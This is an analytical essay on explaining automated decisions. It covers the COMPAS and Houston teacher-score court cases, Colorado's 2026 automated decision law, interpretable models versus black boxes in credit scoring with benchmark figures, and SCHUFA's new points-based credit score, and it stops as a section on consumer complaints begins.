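Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. His pre-sentence report included COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk for reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores when ruling out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision. Loomis argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and that he couldn't check the scores' accuracy because the developer of COMPAS kept its method secret. He also objected that the scores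 described groups rather than him, and that they took account of his sex.

The court rejected the challenge. It reasoned that COMPAS relied largely on Loomis's own answers and on public records of his convictions, so he could check the inputs. He had also seen the same scores as the judge and could argue that they were wrong. The trial judge had given other reasons for the sentence and later said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS.

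The court did attach conditions. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. Pre-sentence reports must include warnings to judges that the company withholds its method, that the scores rest on group data, that some studies have raised concerns about the treatment of minority offenders, and that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.

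The argument about inputs is weak, because a defendant who corrects every wrong answer still can't check how COMPAS combines the answers. The conditions limit the harm, but they also imply that a judge should be able to justify the sentence without the score. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, complained that the court had struggled to understand COMPAS. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so there is no national ruling on the question.

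### The Houston teachers' scores

A federal court in Texas was less satisfied with checking inputs. The Houston school district rated its teachers with software from the company SAS, which compared the growth in their pupils' test results with that of pupils elsewhere in the state. Teachers with low scores could lose their jobs. SAS kept the equations and the source code secret, even from the district. The teachers' union sued, and in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) the court ruled on the district's request to end the case without a trial.

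The judge dismissed the claim that the scores were too irrational for a public employer to use, because such a policy needs only a rational basis and a crude measure can have one. But he let the procedural claim go to trial. Under earlier decisions in that part of the country, a public school teacher with a protected interest in her job must be told the grounds for dismissal in enough detail to show any error in them. A data-entry mistake or a fault in the code could make a score wrong, and the teachers' expert testified that nobody could reproduce the scores without SAS's secret information. The district did not check the scores itself, and said it couldn't promptly correct a mistake because changing one teacher's score could alter everyone else's.

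The district cited SAS's trade secrets. The judge accepted that SAS could keep them, but said the proper remedy would then be to strike down the district's policy. The public body that chose the software therefore bears the consequences of its secrecy. The parties settled in October 2017, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers could not verify.

### Why the two cases came out differently

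The legal tests partly explain the difference. Loomis relied on a right to accurate information at sentencing, and the Wisconsin court was satisfied that he could check the facts about himself. The teachers relied on a right to enough detail to show an error, including an error in the calculation.

The scores also played different roles. The Wisconsin court treated COMPAS as one consideration among several, and the sentencing judge had said it made no difference. In Houston, a score alone could be grounds for dismissal, so a teacher who couldn't challenge it had little else to challenge. It is uncomfortable that a prisoner, who had more to lose, got less access to the calculation than a teacher.

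The Houston ruling is also a weaker precedent than *Loomis*, which is a final judgment of a state's highest court. It came from a trial court, which decided only that the teachers' claim deserved a trial. Neither ruling binds courts in other states. A person challenging a secret government score can use the Houston court's reasoning, but would be wise to show that the score largely determined the decision.

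### Colorado's new law

Colorado passed a broad AI act in 2024, postponed it, and replaced it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It applies when automated technology "materially influences" a decision about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential public services. The law can still apply when a human makes the final decision.

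The 2024 act would have required organisations to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, run risk programmes and carry out impact assessments. The new law drops these duties and relies mainly on disclosure (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The 2024 act expressly required disclosure of the principal reasons for an adverse decision. The official summary of the new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), mentions only a plain-language description of the system's role, which the deployer must send within 30 days. People can also request their data, correct factual errors and ask for human review.

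The state's attorney general, who has to write the detailed rules, put the reasons back. The August draft, Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), requires specific principal reasons and in some respects asks for more than Regulation B:

- If a score was a principal reason, the deployer must state the score and the personal data behind it.
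- If the system inferred something about the person, such as her socioeconomic status, the deployer must identify the inference and the data it came from.
- If one fact led to automatic refusal, the deployer must say so. One sample notice tells an applicant that her income is above a programme's limit of $75,000.

Under the same draft, a deployer breaks the law if it cannot accurately explain the principal reasons why the system influenced the outcome. Fisher Phillips, an employment law firm, concludes that employers could not use a tool whose vendor can't supply the reasons behind an individual output. But the draft lets deployers withhold trade secrets if they tell the person they are doing so. It also changes little for ordinary loan refusals, because a lender that sends the federal notice need only add details of the system, its data sources and the applicant's Colorado rights.

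A revised draft of 6 October deals with the problem of proof that German courts faced in the SCHUFA cases. It presumes that a system materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker looked at an output about the person and the outcome was consistent with it. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this confuses correlation with causation, because a careful reviewer may reach the same conclusion independently. That is true, but the deployer can rebut the presumption with evidence of independent review, which the applicant does not have.

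On 20 November, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave 1 January 2027 as the starting date. Elon Musk's xAI sued over the 2024 act in April 2026, and the case could delay the new law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Business groups want more time, and Crenshaw reports that the attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Fines can reach $20,000 per violation, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026). Until 2030, however, the attorney general must first give an organisation 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed. The law gives individuals no new right to sue, so a rejected tenant who receives a useless explanation depends on the attorney general to act.

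### A list of reasons or an account of the procedure

The invented lender could satisfy Regulation B with a notice listing "missed payment" and "number of recent credit applications". Under *Dun & Bradstreet*, it would have to explain how it actually used the applicant's data. It might write that it refuses people who have missed a payment if they also have a low income or many recent applications, and that all three apply to her.

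The longer answer is more useful. An applicant who received only the list might make fewer credit applications and try again. She would score 0.76 and be refused again, because her low income and the missed payment are enough on their own for a refusal. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment that the graduate student Kerry Thornhill filed on Colorado's October draft, makes a similar point about contesting decisions. A job applicant who is told only that an employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate. If she learns that the employer recorded four months of relevant experience and required twelve, she can dispute the record or how the employer applied the requirement.

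The American list is quicker and easier to get, though. A refused borrower receives it, or at least an offer of it, within weeks, whereas the Austrian customer waited three years for the CJEU's answer alone. The borrower also does not first have to establish whether the bank or the credit bureau made the decision.

Some state rules come closer to the European approach. A Colorado privacy regulation, *4 Colo. Code Regs. § 904-3-9.03*, already calls for a plain-language explanation of the logic used in profiling. From 1 January 2027, Californians will be able to ask how a system processed their information to generate an output. But Zweifel-Keegan notes that California's rules cover only systems that make significant decisions without human involvement, and only businesses above certain size or data thresholds.

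The American list also puts less pressure on lenders to give up black-box models than the European rule does. A post-hoc method can produce a ranked list of factors for any model, and a borrower has no way to check whether the ranking is accurate.

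## Can an interpretable model be as accurate as a black box?

On tables of data like those behind credit scores, interpretable models are often only slightly less accurate than black boxes, although the gap is large for some tasks and the newest black boxes have probably widened it. There is much less evidence that interpretable models can match black boxes on images and text. Lower accuracy is the usual objection to interpretable models, because it means a lender turns away more people who would have repaid and lends to more people who default.

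### Rudin's argument and her proposed rule

Rudin argued in 2019 that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is mostly a myth when the data consist of features that mean something to people. With such data, she wrote, deep networks often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules. She criticised a chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency, that showed the trade-off as a smooth curve, because its axes had no scale and it was not based on any data.

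Rudin also argued that a post-hoc explanation cannot match a black box everywhere, because an explanation that did could replace the black box. People can improve an interpretable model more easily than a black box. Rudin helped to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. The researchers gained more by interpreting their results, correcting errors in the data and false assumptions, and processing the data again.

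People can also see what a readable model leaves out. COMPAS does not consider how serious the defendant's current crime is, so judges have to weigh that themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this.

She proposed that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are. How often the stronger rule would ban a black box depends on how well interpretable models can perform, which depends partly on how people train them.

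### Short decision trees

Each path through a decision tree ends in a leaf, which gives the prediction. A tree that reproduces the invented lender's decisions needs four leaves:

- no missed payment: approve,
- a missed payment and a low income: refuse,
- a missed payment, no low income, but many recent credit applications: refuse,
- a missed payment and neither of the other two: approve.

Traditional algorithms build a tree greedily. They pick the question that best separates the cases, then the next best question for each branch, and never go back to reconsider. According to Rudin, they might use 200 conditions where five would give the same accuracy. Newer algorithms look for the best tree overall, which is the one with the lowest value of

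(share of training cases that the tree gets wrong) + λ × (number of leaves).

The number λ is the penalty for each leaf in the tree. If it is 0.01, an extra leaf has to correct at least 1% of the training cases to be worth including.

The invented lender would have to change the first part of this formula. Every row of its table has a repayment chance above 0.5, so the tree with the fewest errors has a single leaf and approves everyone. The lender should instead count each default as a loss of $780 and each good customer it turns away as a loss of $220. If 5% of applicants have missed a payment but have no other problem, lending to them earns an average of $20 each (0.80 × 220 − 0.20 × 780), or $1 when averaged over all applicants. The tree needs two extra leaves to separate them from other applicants who have missed a payment, so the four-leaf tree beats the two-leaf tree that refuses everyone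 with a missed payment only if the penalty per leaf is less than 50 cents per applicant.

There are far too many possible decision trees to try them all. *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2019) uses a method called branch and bound, which rules out large groups of trees at once. The algorithm stores the best tree found so far. For each unfinished tree, it calculates the best score that any tree grown from it could reach. If that score is worse than the stored tree's score, the algorithm discards the unfinished tree and every tree that could grow from it.

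For example, suppose λ is 0.01 and a tree with a single leaf misclassifies 30% of the cases, which gives a value of 0.31. A tree with 32 leaves has a penalty of 0.32 for its leaves alone. The algorithm can skip trees that large, because even one with no errors would have a worse value. It can also reject leaves that classify too few cases correctly to offset their own penalty.

The problem also splits into smaller ones, as *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) explains. After a first question about missed payments, the best tree for people who answer yes does not depend on the people who answer no, so an algorithm can find the two trees separately.

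*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Optimal trees were much smaller than greedy ones and nearly as accurate, but took about 100 times as long to train. The study allowed each method at most five minutes, so the extra training time should not matter to a lender that retrains its model a few times a year.

### Additive models

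An additive model has a separate curve for each feature. It reads one number off each curve and adds them up:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₘ(xₘ)

p is the chance of repayment, and the left side is its log-odds, which is zero when p is 0.5 and rises as p rises. β₀ is a starting value, and f₁ is the curve for the first feature, x₁. In logistic regression, all the curves are straight lines. In a more flexible model, the income curve might rise steeply and then flatten. The lender can read the curve's height at the applicant's income, which is the exact amount that her income adds to her log-odds, whatever her other features are.

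An explainable boosting machine (EBM) learns these curves from a long series of small decision trees, each correcting some of the earlier trees' errors. Each tree uses only one feature, so the trees for income add up to a single income curve.

The effect of one feature sometimes depends on another, so most modern versions add terms for pairs of features, which people can read as maps. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, tested EBMs on bike-rental data and found that these terms reduced the typical error from 99.8 to 49.4, presumably because the time of day affects rentals differently on working days and weekends.

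Koike objects, however, that the curves and maps of an EBM are often too jagged for an expert to compare with what is known about the subject. There can also be many maps, since the default setting in Koike's tests allows five per feature, or up to 100 for a model with 20 features.

Koike's alternative limits each map to a single smooth hill or valley. For one passenger on the *Titanic*, it adds −0.010, 0.005, −2.012 and 0.097 to get log-odds of about −1.92, a 13% chance of survival. With 15 such maps, the error on the bike data was 66.0, much lower than for an EBM without pairs but higher than for one with them, so the smoother maps reduce accuracy somewhat.

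### Points scores

A points score is an additive model that uses only a few whole numbers. People have designed such scores by hand for about a century, and doctors use hundreds of them. Rudin describes a parole score from 1928 that gave people points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". The score was unfair, but anyone who read it could see why.

Rudin warns that the obvious way to make a score from data, running a logistic regression and rounding the results, tends to give inaccurate scores. The RiskSLIM algorithm instead searches directly among whole numbers from −10 to 10. It minimises a measure of error that gives the most weight to confident mistakes, plus a penalty for each feature used. One of its scores estimates the risk that a released prisoner will be arrested again within three years. A 20-year-old with two prior arrests, neither of them under a local ordinance,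 gets one point for age and one for the arrests, and two points correspond to a risk of 73.1%.

The invented lender could use a score that starts at 94 and subtracts 5 points for a low income, 18 for a missed payment and 10 for many recent credit applications. The lender would approve anyone who scores at least 78. In the table below, the lender's original model stands in for a black box.

| Low income | Missed payment | Many recent credit applications | Black box | Points score |
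|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0.94, approve | 94, approve |
| yes | no | no | 0.88, approve | 89, approve |
| no | yes | no | 0.80, approve | 76, refuse |
| no | no | yes | 0.90, approve | 84, approve |
| yes | yes | no | 0.76, refuse | 71, refuse |
| yes | no | yes | 0.82, approve | 79, approve |
| no | yes | yes | 0.66, refuse | 66, refuse |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.60, refuse | 61, refuse |

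The applicant gets 94 − 5 − 18 − 10 = 61 points. She can check this herself and see that without the missed payment she would have scored 79 points and got the loan.

The score agrees with the black box on seven of the eight profiles. The exception is a person whose only problem is a missed payment, who gets 76 points from the score and 0.80 from the black box.

### Equally good models, different decisions

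It may be impossible to say which model is right about that person. The lender earns $20 on average by approving such people if 80 in 100 of them repay, but loses $20 if only 76 do. Even with records of 400 similar customers, the margin of error on their repayment rate is about four percentage points, so the lender could easily be unable to tell which of the two rates is correct.

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The Rashomon set contains all models of a given kind whose accuracy on a task is nearly the best possible. In symbols, a model f belongs to it if

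L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε,

where L is the average error, f* is the best model and ε is a small margin that the analyst chooses.

Predictive multiplicity occurs when models in this set give the same person different decisions. Choosing an interpretable model does not eliminate it. A second points score could also start at 94 but subtract 6 for a low income, 14 for a missed payment and 8 for many applications. If the black box's estimates are right, both scores are off by 2.5 percentage points on average across the eight rows. But the second score gives the person with only a missed payment 80 points, which is enough for a loan, and it matches all eight of the black box's decisions.

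This person's loan therefore depends on which of two equally readable scores the lender happened to pick. Publishing the chosen score would not reveal this to her, because she would also need to know about the other one. Whether she could have the refusal reversed for this reason is a separate legal question.

### Why a simple model often exists

A large Rashomon set is a problem for people who want consistent decisions, but it makes an accurate simple model more likely to exist. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) explains why. Complicated models can be pictured as points in space, with similar models close together. If the Rashomon set is large, it probably contains a ball of models with some radius δ. If every complicated model also has a simple model within distance δ, then there is a simple model within δ of the ball's centre. That simple model is inside the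 ball and therefore in the Rashomon set, so it is nearly as accurate as the best model.

The argument fails if the set is too small to contain such a ball, or if simple models cannot come close enough to the complicated ones. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) suggests that most real tables of data have large Rashomon sets, but gives an example where the set is tiny because a complicated function determines every outcome without noise. Recognising objects in photographs is probably closer to this case than predicting defaults is.

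The argument is promising for loans because repayment is noisy. People lose jobs, fall ill or get divorced, and the lender's data cannot predict most of this. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) argues that because complicated models easily fit noise as if it were a pattern, analysts do better with a simpler class of models, in which a larger share perform nearly as well as the best. For ridge regression, a type of linear regression, the paper proves that adding noise to the features increases this share. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) concludes that when many models perform about equally well (a large Rashomon effect), there is generally no trade-off between accuracy and simplicity.

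This is a reason to look for a simple model, but it does not show how to find one. A model that is simple in the mathematical sense used here could also still confuse a loan applicant. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) offers a rule of thumb for deciding whether to look for a simple model, and any lender with a data team can apply it. The analyst trains several very different models, such as boosted trees, a neural network and a logistic regression. If they all perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large.

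### COMPAS and the FICO challenge

Rudin's best-known example compares COMPAS with a list of three rules. An algorithm called CORELS found the list in under a minute, using data from Broward County in Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for

- men aged 18 to 20,
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

The list predicts no arrest for everyone else. Rudin reports that the list and COMPAS have similar rates of both kinds of error. The list also gives far fewer opportunities for typing mistakes, which Rudin says have sometimes determined bail decisions. If one entry in a hundred were mistyped, about 3% of forms with three entries would contain an error, compared with about 73% of COMPAS forms. A defendant would more easily notice that the court has the wrong number of prior offences.

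The comparison shows that COMPAS's secrecy and 130 questions did not make it more accurate. But COMPAS did not come from machine learning, so the comparison does not show whether a modern black box could do better. Rudin relies on other studies to answer that question. They found standard and interpretable machine learning about equally accurate for many definitions of reoffending and types of crime.

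The list also predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, including those with clean records. Loomis objected that COMPAS took account of his sex, and this list uses sex much more bluntly. Many judges would refuse to use the list once they had read it, and a readable model lets them make that judgment.

The credit-scoring company FICO ran a more direct test in 2018. It asked researchers to build a black box that predicts credit defaults and then explain it. According to Rudin, interpretable models performed as well as black boxes on FICO's data. An additive model she helped design won one of the prizes, although the organisers had not expected anyone to enter an interpretable model.

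### Benchmarks on tables of data

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a larger and more neutral comparison, tested 16 types of model on 51 datasets, including the same kind of home-equity credit data that FICO used. It scored predictions of yes/no outcomes by AUC. In lending, AUC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen person who defaulted as riskier than a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

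| Task | Logistic regression | EBM | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.801 |
| Consumer credit ("Give Me Some Credit") | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 |
| Credit-card default | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.788 |
| German credit risk | 0.780 | 0.787 | 0.796 |
| Whether a driver accepts a coupon | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.852 |

In 1,000 pairs of home-equity borrowers, the best model ranks 801 correctly and the EBM 799. On all four credit tasks, the gap between the EBM and the best model is no larger than the reported variation between test runs. These figures come from averaging several tuned versions of each model, which makes an EBM harder to read. Without averaging, the EBM loses at most 0.005 on these tasks.

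On the credit card data, the EBM's lead over logistic regression (0.039) is about ten times as large as the best model's lead over the EBM (0.004). A lender would lose little accuracy by replacing its black box with an EBM, and much more by replacing it with logistic regression, though a very large lender might care even about a difference of 0.004.

Black boxes can also be clearly more accurate, as they were on the coupon task. The EBM had a typical error of 1.94 when predicting the noise of aircraft wings, compared with 1.07 for the best model. It also did badly when predicting health risks in pregnancy, with an error of 0.557 compared with 0.405 for the best model. But a method that looks up the most similar past patients had an error of 0.490, and some researchers count that method as interpretable too.

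EBMs look worse in the overall ranking than they do on credit data. Erickson and colleagues use Elo ratings, which depend on how often one model beats another. EBMs are rated 1292, compared with 919 for linear models and 1532 for LightGBM, a popular program for boosted trees. At these ratings, LightGBM should beat an EBM about four times in five. However, the ratings count a win in the third decimal place as much as any other. Erickson and colleagues also measure the size of the gap. Switching from an EBM to the best model on each dataset would have reduced error by 14.4% on average, compared with 8.3% for LightGBM and 30.6% for linear models.

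*Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the new generation of additive models. Billa and colleagues consider it strong evidence against the supposed trade-off, although it covers few other interpretable methods. Billa and colleagues' own tests included no black boxes. EBMs did best overall in those tests, but for yes/no predictions the other methods had no consistent ranking, and a dataset's characteristics did not help predict which would do best. An organisation that tries one interpretable method and finds it inaccurate therefore has little evidence that other interpretable methods would be inaccurate too.

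### Tabular foundation models

Black-box models have improved since then. A tabular foundation model is a large neural network trained in advance on huge numbers of tables, many of them artificial. A lender gives it the records of past customers and a new applicant, and it predicts the applicant's outcome without further training.

*TabPFN-3.5* (Prior Labs, 2026) reports an Elo rating of 1866 for the new model of that name on the updated TabArena, and 1910 for a slower version. A tuned LightGBM has 1404, so the standard version should beat it more than nine times in ten. These results do not include EBMs, and ratings from 2025 are on a different scale. But EBMs were already behind LightGBM, so their average gap to the best model has almost certainly grown.

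The accuracy gap between interpretable and black-box models may not have grown much for credit. In 2025, the best of 16 very different models beat the explainable boosting machine (EBM) by only 0.002 on home-equity data, which suggests that the features contain little more useful information to find. Someone would have to run the comparison to be sure.

TabArena also shuffles its data before testing, so the test cases resemble the training cases, whereas a lender has to predict next year's defaults from last year's customers. On a second benchmark, TabPFN-3.5 came first overall, but carefully tuned conventional neural networks still did best on later periods, unfamiliar groups and very large tables. Those networks are black boxes too, so this result does not directly support interpretable models, but it does show that a lead on shuffled data may not carry over to a lender's own customers.

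Researchers are also trying to combine the two approaches. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a foundation model that produces the curves of an additive model in one step. The network that produces them is still opaque, but people can read and check the curves used to make the prediction. The same paper discusses predictions that are explicitly based on similar past cases, a form of reasoning familiar from medicine and law. A lender would have trouble showing these cases to an applicant, because they contain other customers' data.

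*XNNTab* (2025) presents an interpretable neural network that matches XGBoost, another program for boosted trees, on two datasets but does worse than a black-box network on a third.

### Images, text and raw signals

Rudin's argument depends on meaningful features. A photograph consists of millions of pixels, and no single pixel means much, so a rule such as "refuse if pixel 40,112 is dark" would be short but useless. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought large gains in accuracy for images. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) likewise finds that deep networks generally perform best where data are plentiful, and that additive models are competitive mainly on small tabular datasets.

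For images, the interpretable candidates are neural networks with a last stage that people can read. A prototype network learns small parts of training images that are typical of each category, such as the head of a blue jay. It then measures how similar parts of a new image are to each prototype and adds up the similarities to choose a category. The prototypes are part of the calculation, not a post-hoc explanation of it. Rudin reports that these networks have been about as accurate as the black boxes from which researchers built them.

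That result is encouraging, but an ordinary deep network computes the similarities. A person can see which two patches the network matched, but not whether the match was based on colour, shape or blur. The caption to Rudin's sparrow example says only that one prototype "seems to be comparing" the heads of two birds. A model of this kind explains more than a black box does, but much less than a points score.

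A concept-based network first estimates features that people have named, called concepts, and then calculates its answer from them. For a knee X-ray, it might estimate how narrow the joint is and whether there are bone spurs, and then grade the arthritis. A doctor who disagrees about the bone spurs can correct that estimate and see how the grade changes. But somebody has to choose the concepts and label many images with them, and the network loses accuracy if the list leaves out something important. The numerical estimate for each concept can also carry information about the image that the concept's name does not suggest.

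There are good reasons to keep trying to build accurate interpretable models. Rudin describes a chest X-ray network that had learned to use the word "portable", which appears on images from a certain type of machine. The word had nothing to do with the patient's lungs. She thinks an interpretable model would have revealed this, but concedes that a post-hoc explanation would have too.

For free text, no interpretable model is nearly as accurate as a large language model. An employer could still use a language model to extract facts from each CV, such as qualifications and months of relevant experience, and then rank the applicants with a points score. Nobody could follow how the model extracted the facts, but applicants could check whether they were right. This works less well if the employer wants to judge something vague, like how well a cover letter reads.

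Many decisions about credit and benefits rely mainly on data in tables, so these limits matter less there than in hiring or border control. But Prior Labs points out that companies' tables often include text such as addresses and job titles, and its model performs particularly well on those.

### Objections about what counts as interpretable

Critics complain that nobody has defined interpretability. Rudin thinks the definition has to vary by field, and replies that measures of accuracy vary too. A varying definition is reasonable for researchers but awkward for a law that treats interpretable models differently from black boxes. A regulator could define interpretability one field at a time, for example by listing acceptable forms of credit score.

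It would then have to decide whether EBMs count as interpretable, and much of the evidence depends on that decision. EBMs do so well on credit benchmarks because they are flexible, but Koike thinks this flexibility makes them unreadable. Koike is right about the model as a whole, since few people could hold 100 jagged maps in their heads. But the lender can still tell an applicant exactly how much each curve and map contributed to her score, listing the largest contributions first. An EBM is therefore more useful to refused applicants than to an expert who wants to understand the entire model.

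Lipton raised a similar objection to trees in 2016, arguing that a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. This is true, and it is the reason for the penalty on leaves. An applicant could follow her own path through a tree with 1,000 leaves, which may take only about ten questions, but a regulator could not easily tell whether the whole tree is sensible. A model should therefore not pass a legal test just because it is called a tree.

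The most serious objection, in my reading of the evidence, is about features.

A points score looks simple because somebody has already reduced complicated records to a few features. For a feature such as "many recent credit applications", somebody had to decide what counts as recent and how many is many. A feature could even be the output of another black box, such as a fraud score. Rudin replies that building good features is worth the effort when the stakes are high, and the New York project supports her. But applicants can check their scores only if the lender also tells them how it defined the features. The Austrian court's expert asked for this information when he requested the ranges of raw data behind each value.

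### Applying the rule

Rudin's stronger rule needs a margin within which two models count as equally accurate, because their accuracy is almost never exactly the same. If regulators treat a difference of 0.005 in AUC as equal, the EBM would replace the black box for home-equity credit, consumer credit and credit cards, but not for German credit risk or coupons. If they accept only logistic regression as interpretable, the black box would remain in use on all five tasks.

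Rudin would have the companies that sell black boxes show whether a good enough interpretable model exists. But a company can hardly prove that none exists, since nobody can try every possible model. An outsider usually lacks the data to find one, and companies that charge for each prediction have little reason to look. Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum for an interpretable model and then releasing it to the public.

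The weaker rule is easier to apply, because a company only has to train some interpretable models on its own data and report the results. But the company could deliberately train them badly. Poor settings can also skew a comparison unintentionally. An earlier study found EBMs weaker than a rival method, and Billa and colleagues attribute this to the study having switched off the pairs of features. A regulator that adopts the weaker rule should therefore specify which methods companies must try and how thoroughly they must tune them, or have someone else run the comparison.

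## What happened when SCHUFA replaced its opaque credit score?

SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, has done roughly what Rudin recommends. On 17 March 2026 it launched a score that adds up points for twelve published criteria, and it is phasing out six older scores whose weights it kept secret. It holds data on about 68 million people, so the change affects nearly every adult in the country.

The old scores dated from 2016. There were six, one each for banks, savings banks, cooperative banks, telecommunications companies, retailers and mail-order firms. Consumers usually saw a seventh, the base score, which companies did not use. Reports differ on how much data went into the old scores. *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* (Huertas) gives about 250 data points, while *Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse, 2026) gives about 100 criteria.

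SCHUFA says it changed the score because of new habits, such as taking out small loans and using comparison websites, and because people want control over their data. It presents its openness as voluntary, but Huertas, a lawyer at PwC Legal, notes that other commentators think the CJEU's rulings had left SCHUFA little choice.

### How the points add up

Suppose a 22-year-old woman has lived at her parents' address for ten years and has had a current account with an overdraft since she was 18, but has never had a credit card or a loan. She then moves out to start a job and opens a second current account with lower fees. The points come from SCHUFA's pages and, for three of the loan criteria, from Expatica, a website for people who move abroad.

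| Criterion | Possible points | Before the move | Just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100–264 | 264 | 264 |
| Inquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards, past 12 months | 0–117 | 117 | 82 |
| Inquiries from outside banking, past 12 months | 0–99 | 99 | 99 |
| Time at current address | 0–94 | 63 | 0 |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0–81 | 24 | 24 |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0–69 | 23 | 23 |
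| New instalment loans, past 12 months | 0–66 | 66 | 66 |
| Longest remaining term of an instalment loan | 0–61 | 61 | 61 |
| Mortgage | 0–55 | 0 | 0 |
| Identity check | 0–38 | 38 | 38 |
| Age of newest revolving credit line | 0–36 | 36 | 36 |
| Status of instalment loans | 0–19 | 9 | 9 |
| **Total** | **100–999** | **800** | **702** |

She loses 98 points without missing a payment. Expatica lists the bands as outstanding (776 and above), good (709 to 775), acceptable (642 to 708) and sufficient (641 and below), so she falls from outstanding to acceptable. She loses 35 points for the new account and regains them after a year if she makes no further applications. She loses the other 63 for moving and regains them only after ten years at the new address. If she also closes her old account, she may lose another 23 points, because SCHUFA gives none for a bank contract less than three months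 old.

She can work this out herself, and the order in which she subtracts doesn't change the answer. In SCHUFA's table, going from no account inquiries to one lowers everyone's score by 35 points, whereas in the invented lender's model, the effect of recent credit applications depended on whether the person had also missed a payment.

Unpaid debts are the main exception to adding up points. A company can report a debt that the customer has not disputed and has not paid after at least two written reminders. While the debt is outstanding, SCHUFA calculates no score and instead tells companies that the person has a payment default. Once the person pays, she gets 100 points for this criterion instead of 264, then 135 after a year and 152 after two. SCHUFA also gives no score to minors or to people about whom it has too little data.

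### Is the new score as accurate as the old ones?

SCHUFA says the new score still predicts defaults well. According to Huertas, the company bases this claim on tests by its corporate customers, who have been able to try the score since April 2025. Huertas gives no accuracy figure for the new score or the old ones. The customers' tests are some evidence, since a lender loses money when a score misses people who will default. But the results do not seem to be public, and no independent comparison appears to exist.

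According to Huertas's summary of SCHUFA's published figures, 83% of people stayed in the same band, 9% moved up and 8% moved down, most often from outstanding to good. The old and new scores usually agree, but the figures don't show which predicts better. If the shares hold for everyone on file, more than five million people moved down. If the two systems are about equally accurate, this is predictive multiplicity on a national scale, meaning that similarly accurate models rate the same person differently.

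SCHUFA could settle the matter fairly easily by taking people it scored under both systems in spring 2025, checking who defaulted over the following year, and publishing the AUC of each score, ideally with separate results for young people and recent movers. Consumers can use the published formula to check the arithmetic behind their scores, but outsiders can't test how well the scores predict default because only SCHUFA and its customers have the repayment records.

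The launch therefore shows that a large credit bureau can build a readable score and persuade some lenders to use it, but not yet how much accuracy, if any, those lenders gave up. Huertas advises financial firms to check for themselves whether twelve criteria are enough or whether they need more data.

### How quickly are companies switching?

Most companies were still using the old scores when consumers first saw the new one. SCHUFA said about 25% of the companies that had used its industry scores had switched, a figure Huertas dates to March 2026. Only eight of its 100 largest score customers had done so. SCHUFA expected about half of all customers, and 25 of the largest 100, to have switched by the end of 2026.

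SCHUFA had planned to introduce its new score to the public in late 2025 but postponed the launch because too few companies were ready. At that time, about two-thirds of its largest customers had agreed to switch, according to a *Handelsblatt* report republished by BIIA, a trade association for business information companies.

Banks generally have to notify their supervisor and get its approval before changing scores, which is why SCHUFA is giving them until the end of 2028 to switch. Supervisors presumably want to know whether a bank will still judge its risks properly, so their approval may be the closest thing to an outside test of the score's accuracy. But each approval covers only one bank's use of the score, and consumers get no published result.

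Because of the delay, one of the main promises SCHUFA advertises, that consumers and companies now see the same score, holds only for companies that have switched. The share of decisions made with the new score could be well below 25%, because the largest customers, which probably make the most inquiries, have been slower to switch. A refused applicant who finds 800 points in her SCHUFA account first has to ask which score the company used, because the published table cannot explain a refusal based on one of the old scores.

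### What did people complain about?

vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), dated 18 June, collects complaints about the new system. vzbv is the federation of German consumer organisations. It analysed cases that people had brought to local consumer advice centres between March and May, and that advisers had written up because they seemed particularly striking.

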